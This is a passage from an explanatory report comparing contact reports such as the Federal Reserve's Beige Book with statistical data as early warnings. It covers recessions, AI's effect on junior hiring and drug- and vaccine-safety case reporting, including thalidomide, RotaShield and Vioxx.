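| Earlier growth | 3.4 (0.8) | 2.7 (0.9) |
| Earlier growth, bond yields, news tone | 2.7 (0.9) | 1.6 (1.0) |
| All of these and professional forecasts | 2.5 (1.0) | 1.5 (1.0) |

The Beige Book score still helps predict the current quarter, whichever rival predictors are included. For the next quarter, it loses statistical significance once bond yields and news tone are added, even before the professional forecasts are. News tone remains significant throughout. Du and colleagues suggest that journalists and forecasters may look further ahead, or may already have used the information in the Beige Book. These explanations have opposite implications for a network, because contacts' remarks that forecasters already use are valuable even if they look redundant. The regression can't separate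 the two explanations, and an estimate of 1.5 with a standard error of 1.0 doesn't show that the true effect is zero.

Even in the current quarter, the gain is modest. Earlier growth and the Beige Book score account for 23% of the variation in growth, while earlier growth and news tone account for 24%. Putting everything in one model raises the share to 28%. The index made from newspaper articles therefore does about as well as the one made from thousands of private conversations, although the two overlap only partly.

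Du and colleagues also tested their formulas on quarters from 2020 onwards, which they hadn't used to estimate them. Adding the Beige Book score cut the typical error in the estimate of current growth by 1% to 20%, depending on the starting quarter and the other variables in the model. With only 19 to 22 quarters of data, just two of the twelve comparisons were statistically significant, even by a lenient test. The improvements in those two were about 1% and 6%.

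Holland argued for contacts partly because official data are thin in some places, but the evidence for individual Districts is weaker than for the country as a whole. Du and colleagues compared each Reserve Bank's average score for a year with growth in its District from 2002 to 2023. After they adjusted for each District's usual growth and for whatever affected the whole country that year, a score one point higher went with growth about one percentage point higher. The relationship is statistically significant but explains under 3% of the variation left after those adjustments. When they did not adjust for national swings, the other eleven Districts' scores mattered more than twice as much as the District's own.

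An earlier study, by Rolnick and Runkle in 1999, was more negative about the Beige Book. The scores they assigned by hand explained about 30% of the variation in current-quarter growth, while professional forecasts explained about two-thirds. The scores added nothing once the forecasts were in the model. The study used the government's first estimate of growth and data going back to 1970, and either choice may have favoured the forecasters. It also scored only the national summary, which research on recessions suggests was the least informative part of the Beige Book.

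### Recessions, and how far ahead

A committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when American recessions began and ended. It waits until the data leave little doubt, often for many months, so it is easy to identify turning points sooner. Gascon and Martorana found that a model using only their word scores and shock indexes typically dated turning points long before the committee announced them, and more accurately than other widely cited measures. This lead is useful, but the model is again identifying current conditions rather than forecasting.

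Du and colleagues found that the Beige Book was better at tracking recessions than growth. They compared models using a measure of fit that penalises extra variables, where lower is better. For identifying a recession in the current quarter, the Beige Book model had a value of 38, against 51 for news tone, 70 for professional forecasts and 75 for bond yields. For the next quarter, the values were 61, 72, 97 and 97. The Beige Book score remained significant for both quarters when the model included all its rivals. The estimated risk of recession is very low until that score falls below about −0.7, then climbs steeply. This is their strongest result, but the United States had only five recessions between 1980 and 2019, so there are few cases for fitting a formula with five inputs.

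*Regional Economic Sentiment* (Filippou, Garciga and colleagues, 2024), a Cleveland Fed study, scored the text of 468 editions. The text was best at identifying the phase the economy was already in, and its predictive power dropped at three and six editions ahead.

Burke and Nelson (2025), in *The Beige Book's Value for Forecasting Recessions*, asked whether the Beige Book's text adds information to financial market data, which are free to consult and reflect news within seconds. The District reports improved a model of recession risk over the next three months, even when the model included bond yields and share prices. Over six months they looked redundant. Over twelve months, adding them reduced false alarms but also made the model miss more of the months that came before a recession.

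On data the model had not seen, the three-month version with the Beige Book detected the short recession that began in August 1990, while the version with only market data missed it. The Beige Book version also detected the Great Recession sooner, but only after it had begun. At twelve months, market data alone gave warning of the Great Recession well in advance, and adding the Beige Book made the warning late. William Poole's phone calls in October 2007 picked up the weakness about two months before the recession officially began, but the scored text from all twelve Districts gave no comparably early signal.

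Even these dates make the models' warnings look slightly earlier than they were. Burke and Nelson declare a recession when the estimated risk reaches 50% in two successive editions, and then date it back to the first. A reader at the time would have had to wait about six weeks for the second edition to get the warning.

These studies agree that the District reports hold more information than the national summary. Burke and Nelson found no significant link between the summary's tone and recession risk in any of their models, whereas the District reports mattered at three months. They think the summary has to leave out too much detail. Filippou and colleagues found the same. They also found that Minneapolis and Philadelphia had no detectable influence on the summary's tone, although they were two of the five Districts whose reports best identified the current state of the economy. Since 2021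 the summary has also been more positive than the average District report. Anyone running a standing network should therefore keep and analyse the original reports, because editing them into a readable summary removes some of the signal.

### The false alarms after 2021

Garciga and Mitchell (2025), in *Forecasting US Recessions in Real-Time Using Regional Economic Sentiment*, came closest to reproducing what a reader could have known at the time. They estimated their model on editions up to the end of 1984 and used it to judge the risk of recession in January 1985. They then added that month's edition, estimated the model again, and repeated this until September 2025. A plain average of the twelve District scores worked best, and the national summary alone worked worst.

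The accuracy score is how often the model gives a higher recession risk to a randomly chosen recession month than to a randomly chosen month outside a recession. Random guessing would score 0.5. The District average scored 0.96 for the current month, or 0.99 if the test stops in 2019.

The model then gave three false alarms, as Garciga and Mitchell acknowledge. Its estimated recession risk jumped in November 2022, in October and November 2023, and in April 2025, but no recession followed. The April 2025 alarm has an obvious cause. Sentiment fell sharply in all twelve Districts after the United States announced new tariffs on 2 April, so the contacts were reporting a real shock.

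The two earlier alarms are more worrying because they have no such specific explanation. Before 2021, strong growth raised the Beige Book's score and high inflation lowered it. Since then, neither has had a detectable effect, while the score's estimated response to interest rates has become five times as large. The score has also moved with uncertainty about economic policy, which has been unusually high. Business people apparently felt gloomier than their sales justified, as consumers did.

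*Has the Beige Book become disconnected from economic data?*, a Dallas Fed article by Assanie, Dixon and Kerr, offers an explanation based more on who the contacts are. It scores the opening line of each District's report ("rose moderately" counts as +2) and weights the Districts by the size of their economies. The resulting index followed growth and employment closely from 2016 until the pandemic and has mostly run below them since. From mid-2022 most new jobs were in health care, education, government and utilities. The Beige Book gives these sectors little space and concentrates on construction, manufacturing and retail because those usually turn down first. Shop owners also had to offer discounts to keep customers, so they felt squeezed while total spending held up.

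Musalem's argument depends on the contacts' bias being steady, and for more than thirty years it seems to have been steady enough. After 2021 the bias shifted, and Fed economists established how only after several years of false alarms. Combining sources helped somewhat. In Burke and Nelson's test, adding the Beige Book to market data reduced false alarms in late 2022 and 2023.

### The autumn when the figures stopped

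During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, contact reports came out without some of the usual official figures, which was unusual. The jobs figures due on 3 October didn't appear. Reuters pointed out that the new Beige Book came out on 15 October, the day the Bureau of Labor Statistics had planned to publish inflation figures, which it postponed to 24 October.

In that edition of the Federal Reserve's *National Summary* (2025), three Districts reported slight to modest growth, five no change and four a slight softening. Employment was largely stable, but in most Districts more employers than before were cutting staff through layoffs or by not replacing workers who left. They blamed weak demand, uncertainty and, in some cases, investment in AI.

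Fed chairman Jerome Powell said the central bank was using private hiring data and accounts from hundreds of businesses. According to Rugaber (2025), in *Shutdown delays release of Labor Department's monthly inflation report*, he added that there are fewer substitutes for official data on inflation and growth than for data on jobs. Some of the regional Banks' hard data also came from agencies closed by the shutdown, as the business programme Marketplace noted, so the Banks lost some of the figures they normally check their contacts' reports against.

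The contacts' reports on jobs were consistent with the other evidence. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2025), for the meeting of 28–29 October, describe a labour market that was gradually cooling without sharp deterioration. The Chicago Fed's estimate of unemployment rose slightly to 4.4% in September and stayed there in October, according to the American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. The reports on growth matched less well. The Fed's staff judged that spending by households and private investors had kept growing at a solid pace in the third quarter, whereas the contacts' accounts, mostly from the last weeks of that quarter, indicated little change overall. Assanie and colleagues found the same gap after the pandemic.

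The shutdown also shows how much the lead time of contact reports depends on when official figures come out. The October payroll count would normally have appeared on 7 November, 19 days before the first Beige Book to include anything from the middle of October, which the Federal Reserve published on 26 November. But the Bureau postponed the October count and published it with November's, on 16 December according to Continuum Economics' *FOMC Minutes from October 29 and data postponements reinforce doubts*. That delay alone put the Beige Book 20 days ahead.

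The contacts' reports for October were not followed by an official unemployment rate, because the Bureau did not collect that month's household data. According to a remark quoted by Axios, "we probably ... will never actually know for sure" what the rate was. The reports are among the few records of that month's labour market, and nobody can now check them against the usual official figure.

Policymakers relied more on the reports, but they seem to have treated having to do so as a reason to go slowly. The Standard's *Many Fed policymakers at last meeting were opposed to December rate cut* quotes minutes in which many participants wanted to be deliberate, partly because of "reduced availability of key economic data". Powell had also said that the lack of official unemployment and inflation figures could slow the Fed's pace. Even with eight editions a year and decades of practice in reading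 them, policymakers didn't regard contact reports as a replacement for the official figures.

### Swings that have happened before

All of this evidence concerns recessions and recoveries, which recur. Garciga and Mitchell could use past recessions to calculate that the best threshold for calling a recession was a 26% risk, though they admit that the choice benefited from hindsight. There are no comparable past episodes for AI's effects on work, patients or pupils. If one in ten reports from a network's contacts mentioned cuts in junior hiring, there would be no earlier cases to show what usually follows.

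The pandemic's supply-chain trouble is the closest thing to a counterexample in the Beige Book. Du and colleagues counted phrases such as "supply chain" and "supply disruption" and found that mentions rose higher than ever before in the archive. The count tracked the New York Fed's index of supply-chain pressure, which combines 27 variables and comes out later. So contacts can report something new in their own words, without a model trained on earlier cases. But Du and colleagues chose the phrases after the event and had an index to compare the count with. A network on AI would have to pick its phrases in advance or search for unfamiliar ones, and no such index exists for the employer's empty junior posts.

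In a related count, mentions of layoffs, hiring freezes and similar terms often jumped just before unemployment peaked, which Du and colleagues regard as a possible early warning. But unemployment usually rises for months before it peaks, so the jump may come long after the rise began.

The scoring method would also need rethinking. FinBERT judges whether a sentence is good or bad financial news. If a law firm reports that it raised profits by taking on fewer trainees, FinBERT could well count the sentence as positive, and more such reports would raise the score. The existing contacts are also concentrated in the wrong sectors. Hospitals, schools and regulators belong largely to health care, education and government, which Assanie and colleagues found the Beige Book barely covers, so its half-century of text offers little evidence of how well reports from such institutions would work.

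## AI and jobs: contact reports set beside payroll data

The Federal Reserve's contacts and economists who work with payroll records have both followed AI's effect on jobs for several years, so their reports can be compared by date. The comparison needs the date each change began as well as the date each source published something about it. Without the start date, a source that reports a change a month after the others looks only slightly late, even if all of them missed the first three years.

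### What contacts said, edition by edition

*A Beige Book Turning Point*, a blog post that traces AI through the Beige Book, found that contacts in 2022 and 2023 mostly described strong demand for AI-related IT services and some hiring of people with AI skills, not job losses. By 2023 some firms were also using automation and AI to cover repetitive work or posts they couldn't fill.

In September 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) reported that contacts in multiple Districts were reducing head counts by not replacing people who left, and that new AI tools sometimes made this easier. In the 15 October edition, published during the shutdown, some contacts gave investment in AI as a reason for cutting staff. The 26 November summary included the line about entry-level positions that Fortune quoted. In the same sentence, the Federal Reserve reported that AI had made existing workers productive enough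 to curb new hiring, which is less dramatic but probably describes more firms.

The 2026 editions don't show a steady build-up. In April, most Districts reported that AI had not yet significantly affected overall staffing, although the Federal Reserve added that AI had allowed many firms in some Districts to delay or reduce hiring. In July, the Federal Reserve's national summary mentioned only that firms in a few Districts were using more AI to screen applicants or raise productivity. CFI.co's *AI and the US Workforce* (2026) concluded from the July edition that AI was showing up in capital spending but not yet in layoffs. The day before that edition came out, the chief executive of a large bank told analysts that it had cut jobs by 30% or 40% in some "discrete areas".

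The September 2026 summary had a single sentence on AI and labour demand, with effects in both directions, but the Federal Reserve's District chapters gave the detail behind it:

- In New York, an employment agency saw weaker demand for entry-level staff in technology and administrative support, partly because of AI. Employers still struggled to find AI engineers.
- In Cleveland's District, some contacts hired people to expand their use of AI, and others needed fewer administrative staff.
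- In Richmond's, one financial institution was rethinking its entry-level posts. An IT firm was losing consulting work because its customers were reorganising around AI tools.
- In Atlanta's, more firms were using AI, but most did not expect it to lead to significant cuts in the near term.
- In San Francisco's, contacts credited AI for about half of their productivity gains, and ordinary improvements such as training for the rest.

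In the edition of 14 October 2026, firms in five Districts linked AI to reduced staffing, delayed hiring or fewer new jobs in future. *美联储褐皮书* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社), gives examples from two Districts. Some large organisations in New York were cutting particular posts or delaying hiring as they built AI into their operations, and a business services firm in Chicago's District was letting its workforce shrink through attrition. In the Federal Reserve's Minneapolis chapter, IT staffing contacts reported no layoffs due to AI but fewer new jobs.

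The quiet pattern continued in at least one District in the November 2026 edition. *Beige Book Finds Modest Growth amid Ongoing Cost Pressures* (Davidson, 2026) summarises the Atlanta Fed's chapter, in which employment was stable, few contacts reported layoffs and a minority of firms said hiring had picked up. The summary doesn't mention AI as an influence on staffing, but it does mention data centres as a source of work for builders and manufacturers.

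### Was October 2026 a first?

Ehsan (2026), in *The Fed Just Found AI Is Starting to Cost Jobs*, wrote that the October edition brought AI into the Fed's reporting on jobs "across a meaningful share of the country for the first time". The Fed's own text contradicts this claim if it means that AI's effect on jobs was a new subject. The national summary had connected AI with smaller head counts thirteen months earlier, and with entry-level posts eleven months earlier. The April 2026 summary made almost the same point as October's, but referred to "some" Districts instead of five.

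Ehsan's wording is narrower, since it depends on what counts as a meaningful share of the country. The summaries of September, October and November 2025 and of April, July and September 2026 do not give the number of Districts reporting that AI was holding back staffing, so they can't show whether five was a record or whether the underlying change was new.

The September 2026 chapters suggest that it was a small step. New York, Cleveland and Richmond all had contacts who linked AI to weaker demand for some kind of worker. A bank in the Philadelphia District was hiring fewer back-office staff because of "automation", which may or may not mean AI. A writer counting Districts in September could therefore have reported three or four, depending on whether Philadelphia was included.

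The Bank that drafts the national summary also changes. New York drafted the April summary, Chicago the July one, Minneapolis the September one and Philadelphia the October one. One Bank may count Districts where another writes "some". A shift in wording can therefore come from the contacts, the District staff or the Bank that drafted the summary, which makes the summary a poor way to follow a slow change. A standing network could largely avoid this problem by asking each contact the same question about AI every time and publishing the number of contacts who gave each answer.

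The firms in the October edition were leaving posts empty, postponing hiring or expecting to create fewer jobs, although the headline on Ehsan's article described AI as "starting to cost jobs". Employment rose modestly in three Districts and slightly in five, according to 财联社, and didn't change in the other four.

### How many businesses use AI

Besides contacts' reports, the Census Bureau's business survey, conducted every two weeks, has provided timely data on AI adoption since it began asking about AI in September 2023. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board note, Allen (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI grew by 68%, or 3.9 percentage points, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rise from just under 6% to just under 10%. The survey also showed growth slowing in the second quarter of 2025, which contacts' remarks about using "more"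 AI could hardly have revealed.

About 9% of the firms surveyed at the start of 2025 expected to be using AI by the middle of the year, and the share using it in June roughly matched that forecast. Holland claimed that one of the main advantages of talking to contacts is that they can describe their plans. For AI adoption, one extra survey question also captured firms' plans and measured how common they were.

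The survey's weakness was that in November 2025 it switched to a broader question about AI use in any business function. Allen shows that the effect varied by industry. The reported rate jumped by 10.6 percentage points (47%) in professional services and by 7.5 points (159%) in manufacturing. A factory that used AI to write invoices but not to make anything could answer no in September and yes in December. Anyone who overlooked the new wording would think that AI use in manufacturing had more than doubled in a few weeks. The Bureau had good reasons for the change, but the new question broke the series just as contacts were starting to talk about entry-level jobs.

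Estimates of AI adoption also depend on whether a survey counts firms or workers. At the end of 2025, the Census survey found that about 18% of firms had adopted AI. In November, the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions individuals, found that about 41% of the workforce used generative AI for work. The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which asks executives, estimated that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted some form of AI, and 54% at firms using large language models. Allen attributes much of the gap to firm size. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while those with at least 250 make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. Large firms are the most likely to use AI, so weighting by employees gives a much higher figure.

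Reserve Banks can add one-off questions to a regular survey, as the Atlanta Fed did. Such questions are quick to ask, but the Atlanta Fed had asked them only once when Allen wrote, so the answers showed the level of AI use but not its trend. They also showed that adoption can be shallow, since 35% of the executives used AI for no more than an hour a week. The Cleveland Fed asked workforce development boards, the local bodies that organise training and job placement, about AI and included the results in the September 2026 Beige Book. Most boards already used it, the rest planned to within a year, and half described it as partly integrated into their work. Such questions reach public bodies that the Fed's business surveys usually leave out. A network of schools and hospitals would also need to reach such bodies.

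Allen also notes that senior leaders may feel pressure to say they are using AI because it looks efficient. Research on this survey found that executives expected larger productivity gains and lower employment than workers did. The same problem applies to the Fed's contact reports, since many of its contacts are executives.

### What payroll records showed

The first widely discussed numbers on junior jobs came in August 2025, when the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* They used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for about one in six American workers. Their finding was that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while older workers and less exposed occupations saw no such disruption. (An *exposed* occupation here is one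 with many tasks that AI could help with or do. The word has nothing to do with exposure as the denominator of a rate of harm.)

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) turned this study into a monthly series. The method goes roughly like this:

1. Keep only firms that used ADP throughout the five years ending in April 2026, so that firms joining or leaving cannot create a false trend. This leaves 25,000 firms, which had 4.6 million workers with a known occupation in November 2022.
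2. Rank more than 730 occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI, and divide them into five groups.
3. Follow employment in each group separately for each age band.

Since November 2022, employment among workers of all ages has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed group and 2.0% in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it has also grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed group, but has fallen by 3.8% a year in the most exposed. Over the 41 months to April 2026, those two rates compound to a gap of about 18%. This is close to the 19% gap between young workers in the most exposed jobs and their peers found in the August 2026 paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. The numbers of young software developers and customer service staff have dropped substantially, while the number of young home health aides has risen.

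The Lab also found that young people's employment fell, or grew more slowly, in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI. It found no clear pattern in occupations where people mostly work with AI. This fits the idea that AI is replacing some junior work, but the evidence is a correlation across occupations.

Other economists dispute the cause more than the pattern. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists their results fairly. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger, using résumés and job advertisements, found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with those that didn't. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring, whereas Brynjolfsson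 and colleagues say their result holds after adjusting for it. A study by Tucker suggests that some of the decline in early-career hiring may have started before ChatGPT's release.

Evidence from France and Canada is also mixed. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026). Hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else caused at least part of the drop.

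### Which source was first

The table collects these dates. Its third column covers the first of the regular or widely discussed figures above, and its last column covers the Beige Book.

| Change | When it began | Figures | Contact reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses take up AI | Before September 2023 | Census survey, which has asked since September 2023 | 2022–2023, mostly as demand for AI services |
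| Fewer young workers in exposed jobs | After November 2022, or earlier if Tucker is right | August 2025, payroll study | By September 2025 for smaller head counts, November 2025 for entry-level posts |
| Fewer jobs overall | No clear sign yet | Studies find little or no effect | April 2026, no significant effect in most Districts |

Contacts mentioned AI before the Census Bureau asked about it, but their reports showed only that firms were interested in it, which was clear from newspapers by 2023. Once the Census survey began, it was much more informative than the contact reports and roughly as fast. In July 2026 the Beige Book reported that firms in a few Districts were using more AI. By then the Census survey had been tracking AI's spread for almost three years, with breakdowns by industry and firm size.

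The contact reports gave little or no early warning on hiring. The payroll study appeared in August 2025, and the national summary connected AI with smaller workforces by September. The summary mentioned entry-level posts on 26 November, about three months after the study had identified young workers as the group affected. By then some contacts may have read about the study, so their remarks are not fully independent confirmation of it.

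If the gap started to open soon after November 2022, both sources took more than two and a half years to make it public. ADP was accumulating the records the whole time, but it took that long for somebody to sort them by age and occupation. The contact reports might have revealed the gap earlier. In 2023 some contacts were already saying that AI was covering repetitive work, and the Reserve Banks could have asked those firms whether they still meant to hire as many beginners. The national summaries show no sign that they did. For those who would use reports to decide what to measure, this is a missed opportunity rather than evidence against their view, because the contacts had already made the remark that should have prompted the question.

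The Beige Book has been quicker with news since then. The October 2026 edition came out nine days after its cut-off, whereas the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's note, last updated on 10 August, had data to April. Contacts also describe how firms cut back. Firms may be wrong about AI's part in their decisions, but they know whether they advertised a job. Payroll records show that a firm has fewer young employees than before, but not whether a manager closed a post or failed to fill it, or whether the firm expects to create fewer posts next year.

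Ehsan's article claimed that the October edition had caught something that "the jobs data hasn't shown yet", but data on young workers in particular occupations had shown the pattern for more than a year. The article is right only about the headline figures. New claims for unemployment benefit were low, at 197,000 in the week ending 3 October 2026, and unemployment had edged up only from 4.1% to 4.2%.

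No source was first to detect a change in total employment, because there has been no clear change. In April 2026 contacts in most Districts reported no significant effect on overall staffing, and the Budget Lab at Yale, using the monthly household survey, found little relationship between exposure to AI and changes in employment. The contacts deserve some credit for not raising a false alarm in a year of alarming headlines. Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis, using data to 2024, even found that exposure to AI was associated with higher employment across whole sectors.

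A rough calculation shows why junior jobs could disappear without noticeably changing total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the Stanford sample, and the most exposed occupations had 38.3% of its jobs. If young workers were spread across occupations in the same proportions as everyone else, about 2.8% of the sample were young people in the most exposed jobs. Losing 18% of them lowers total employment by about 0.5% over 41 months. In an economy with 160 million jobs, that is about 800,000 jobs, or 20,000 a month. A loss of that size would not show up in the monthly jobs figure, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises twice. The true effect on the total is probably smaller, since this calculation attributes the whole 18% loss to AI and assumes that none of those young people found other work.

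### Why a single contact may not notice

The same sample shows how little an individual employer would see. On the assumption just made, the 25,000 firms employed about 130,000 young people in the most exposed jobs in 2022, an average of about five each:

4,600,000 × 0.074 × 0.383 ÷ 25,000 ≈ 5.2

If that group shrinks by 3.8% a year, the average firm loses one of these jobs about every five years. Its personnel manager couldn't tell that loss from ordinary staff turnover and would have no reason to mention it to a Reserve Bank. But across all 25,000 firms the losses total about 5,000 jobs a year, which anybody with the payroll records can see. Losses vary widely between firms, and a large bank that has cut some departments by a third certainly knows about it. That may be why New York's examples in October 2026 came from large organisations.

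The Fed's questions make the slow decline even harder to see. Contacts compare the present with six or eight weeks ago, and a fall of 3.8% a year is only about half a per cent over seven weeks. A manager can accurately answer "no change" eight times a year while the firm ends the year with fewer juniors. There is also no event to report, as there is with a layoff, which has a date, a list of names and sometimes a legal notice. A post that nobody refills appears in no count of layoffs and may not even have been a deliberate decision. The manager may have waited a few months because orders were weak, found that the team was coping with the help of an AI tool, and never advertised the job.

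Contacts may also attribute some of AI's effects to other causes. AI reduced demand for the consulting services of the IT firm in Richmond's District, and if the firm had hired fewer graduates as a result, it might well have blamed weak sales. Its customers, who had adopted the AI, would have had no empty posts to report.

Contacts who deal with many employers are best placed to notice slow changes in hiring. An employment agency in New York and IT staffing firms in Minneapolis's District both described weaker demand for particular kinds of worker, which a single employer could not have known. In Philadelphia's District, non-profit staffing contacts had longer waiting lists for entry-level placements because more people wanted them and there were fewer openings. These contacts didn't mention AI, and the cause may lie elsewhere, but a report like theirs could prompt an economist to check payroll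 records. Agencies do lose sight of a vacancy when an employer starts to recruit directly. A network designed to detect slow changes would include several such intermediaries and ask employers how many beginners they hired this year and last, instead of whether anything had changed since the previous call.

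## How early case reports have found harm, from medicines to chatbots

Medicines and vaccines allow a more precise test of early warning than junior jobs do, because researchers have dated the first reports, the regulators' decisions and the studies that settled each case. Regulators have sometimes acted within weeks on a few reports, but in one well-known case most reports arrived after the product had left the market. The kind of harm seems to explain much of this difference.

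### Three harms that doctors noticed

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors also prescribed for morning sickness. The best-known report about it is a short letter by an Australian obstetrician, *Thalidomide and Congenital Abnormalities* (McBride, 1961), which *The Lancet* published on 16 December 1961. McBride wrote that about 1.5% of babies have congenital abnormalities, but that he had seen multiple severe ones in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug. He didn't say how many births this was based on, and he ended by asking whether readers had seen the same.

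The letter came too late to be a warning. The drug company had announced on 2 December that it would withdraw thalidomide, according to *The clinical case report*, a review of the merits and limits of such reports. Two weeks before the announcement, according to Sydney University Press, the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz had told a conference that 41 of 46 mothers of babies with the characteristic limb defect had taken the drug early in pregnancy.

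Action came 14 days after Lenz's talk. But *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* dates the first German cases to 1959 and puts the number of affected infants at about 12,000. The James Lind Library's *thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect* adds that both doctors warned the company, which gave in only after the popular press had taken up the story. Doctors saw the defect early because it was so striking, but it took time to connect the cases with the drug and then to persuade the company.

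By the time the FDA licensed RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, on 31 August 1998, the United States had VAERS to collect such reports. In the trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 others had developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one segment folds into the next. The difference could easily have been chance, but the label mentioned intussusception and included a request to report cases. Between 18 December 1998 and 2 June 1999, VAERS received ten reports of intussusception after RotaShield, compared with four after all other vaccines in the previous eight years. On 16 July 1999, 210 days after the first report, the CDC had 15 reports and recommended postponing the vaccine.

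The number of reports was not alarming by itself. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* estimated how many cases would have occurred by chance. Before the vaccine existed, hospitals in New York admitted 51 infants with intussusception a year for every 100,000 infants. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, so the expected number of cases in the week after a dose was:

1,500,000 ÷ 52 × 51 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 14.7

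VAERS had 12 cases with symptoms in that week, slightly fewer than chance would produce. The analysts were worried anyway because they knew many cases go unreported. Most of the cases also came within a few days of the first of the three doses.

They asked for other data. At Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, the rate in the week after a dose was about seven times the rate in infants who had never had the vaccine, but that figure was based on a single case. Minnesota had a similar rate, based on three cases. The CDC called none of this conclusive but acted because the three sources agreed. Postponing vaccination also carried little risk, because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country.

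Two larger studies, which the CDC had started because of the VAERS reports, then confirmed the suspicion. According to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, infants three to seven days past a first dose were 37 times more likely to have the obstruction than unvaccinated infants in one study, and 30 times more likely in the other. The extra risk was between one case in 5,000 vaccinated infants and one in 11,000. The manufacturer had recalled the vaccine by October 1999. The reports therefore gave warning about three months before the full studies did, and without them those studies might have started much later.

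By the end of 1999, VAERS held 112 reports of cases that began before 15 August. Publicity prompted most of the reports, but doctors confirmed nearly all the cases. In this instance, stimulated reporting mainly added real cases that had gone unreported.

The response to the Johnson & Johnson Covid-19 vaccine was faster still. The FDA authorised it on 27 February 2021, and on 13 April, 45 days later, the FDA and the CDC recommended a pause after six reports of clots in the veins that drain the brain, combined with a low platelet count. Low platelets normally make clots less likely, so the combination stands out, and doctors had just described similar cases in Europe after the AstraZeneca vaccine. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports that by 21 April physicians had confirmed 15 cases of the syndrome in 7.98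 million doses, or about 1.9 per million. All were in women, and symptoms began 6 to 15 days after vaccination.

This network had two advantages that most AI reporting lacks. Health workers were legally required to report serious events after an emergency-authorised vaccine, and officials knew how many doses had been given. They could therefore calculate a rate within days and weigh the harm against the benefit. The CDC's advisers estimated that resuming the vaccine would prevent between 3,926 and 9,395 hospital admissions over six months, against 26 expected cases of the syndrome. On 23 April they voted 10 to 4 to resume, with a warning. By then the pause had reduced the share of adults willing to take this vaccine, from 49% beforehand to 19% on 19 April.

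### The heart attacks that few people reported

Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, reached the market in 1999, and more than 80 million people took it. The manufacturer withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Trials took years to establish this. A trial submitted to the FDA in June 2000 found heart attacks in 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. At first, the accepted explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. The label gained a warning in April 2002, and a trial against placebo settled the question in 2004.

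Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, looked back at the reports on rofecoxib in VigiBase, the global database of case reports. The first report of a heart attack with rofecoxib as the suspect came in the last quarter of 2003. The statistical measure of suspicion crossed its usual threshold a year later, after the drug had been withdrawn. VigiBase eventually received 2,422 such reports, and 93% of the heart attacks in them had happened while the drug was still on sale. An analyst who looked only at when the reports arrived would have wrongly concluded that the surge in heart attacks began after the withdrawal.

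At the rates in the first trial, rofecoxib caused about one extra heart attack for every 250 patients. A doctor with 50 patients on the drug would probably have seen no extra heart attacks, and many people who take painkillers for arthritis are at risk of heart attacks anyway. *The Tell-Tale Heart*, a study of hospital data on rofecoxib, concludes that a clinician was very unlikely to connect a heart attack with the drug, and so unlikely to report it. A personnel manager who loses one junior post every five years would have similar trouble identifying the cause.

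Routine health records would have given an earlier warning. Patadia and colleagues searched databases covering 30 million patients in four European countries and found that a strong signal was present by the third quarter of 2000, about four years before VigiBase had one. They acknowledge that their method did not adjust for differences between patients who took the drug and those who didn't, and that getting the data could have delayed the signal by six months to a year.

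Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, looked for harm from rofecoxib in British doctors' records and got a slower but still useful result. The link appeared two years after the drug's launch when they compared each patient's use of it just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use in earlier months. It took three years to appear when they compared patients who had such an event with similar patients who hadn't.

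Both studies began with the drug and the harm already identified. An analyst in 2001 would have had to check thousands of drug and harm combinations and sort out many false alarms. Even so, the rofecoxib case strongly supports people who would rather improve quantitative monitoring than collect more reports, because the harm was in the records for years before doctors began reporting it.

### Which harms reports can find

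Case reports work well for rare events that doctors readily blame on a drug, according to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a guide to the statistical screening of reports. Events that are common anyway, such as heart disease and cancer, are easier to study in health-care databases. The CDC explained that it could detect RotaShield's harm because an unusual event followed vaccination closely and happened about once in 10,000 doses. It expected much more difficulty with disorders that begin late or develop gradually.

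An illness's rarity depends on the period considered, as RotaShield also shows. About one infant in 2,000 develops intussusception in an ordinary year, but far fewer do in any given week. Without the dates of the doses, the 15 cases would have looked much less unusual.

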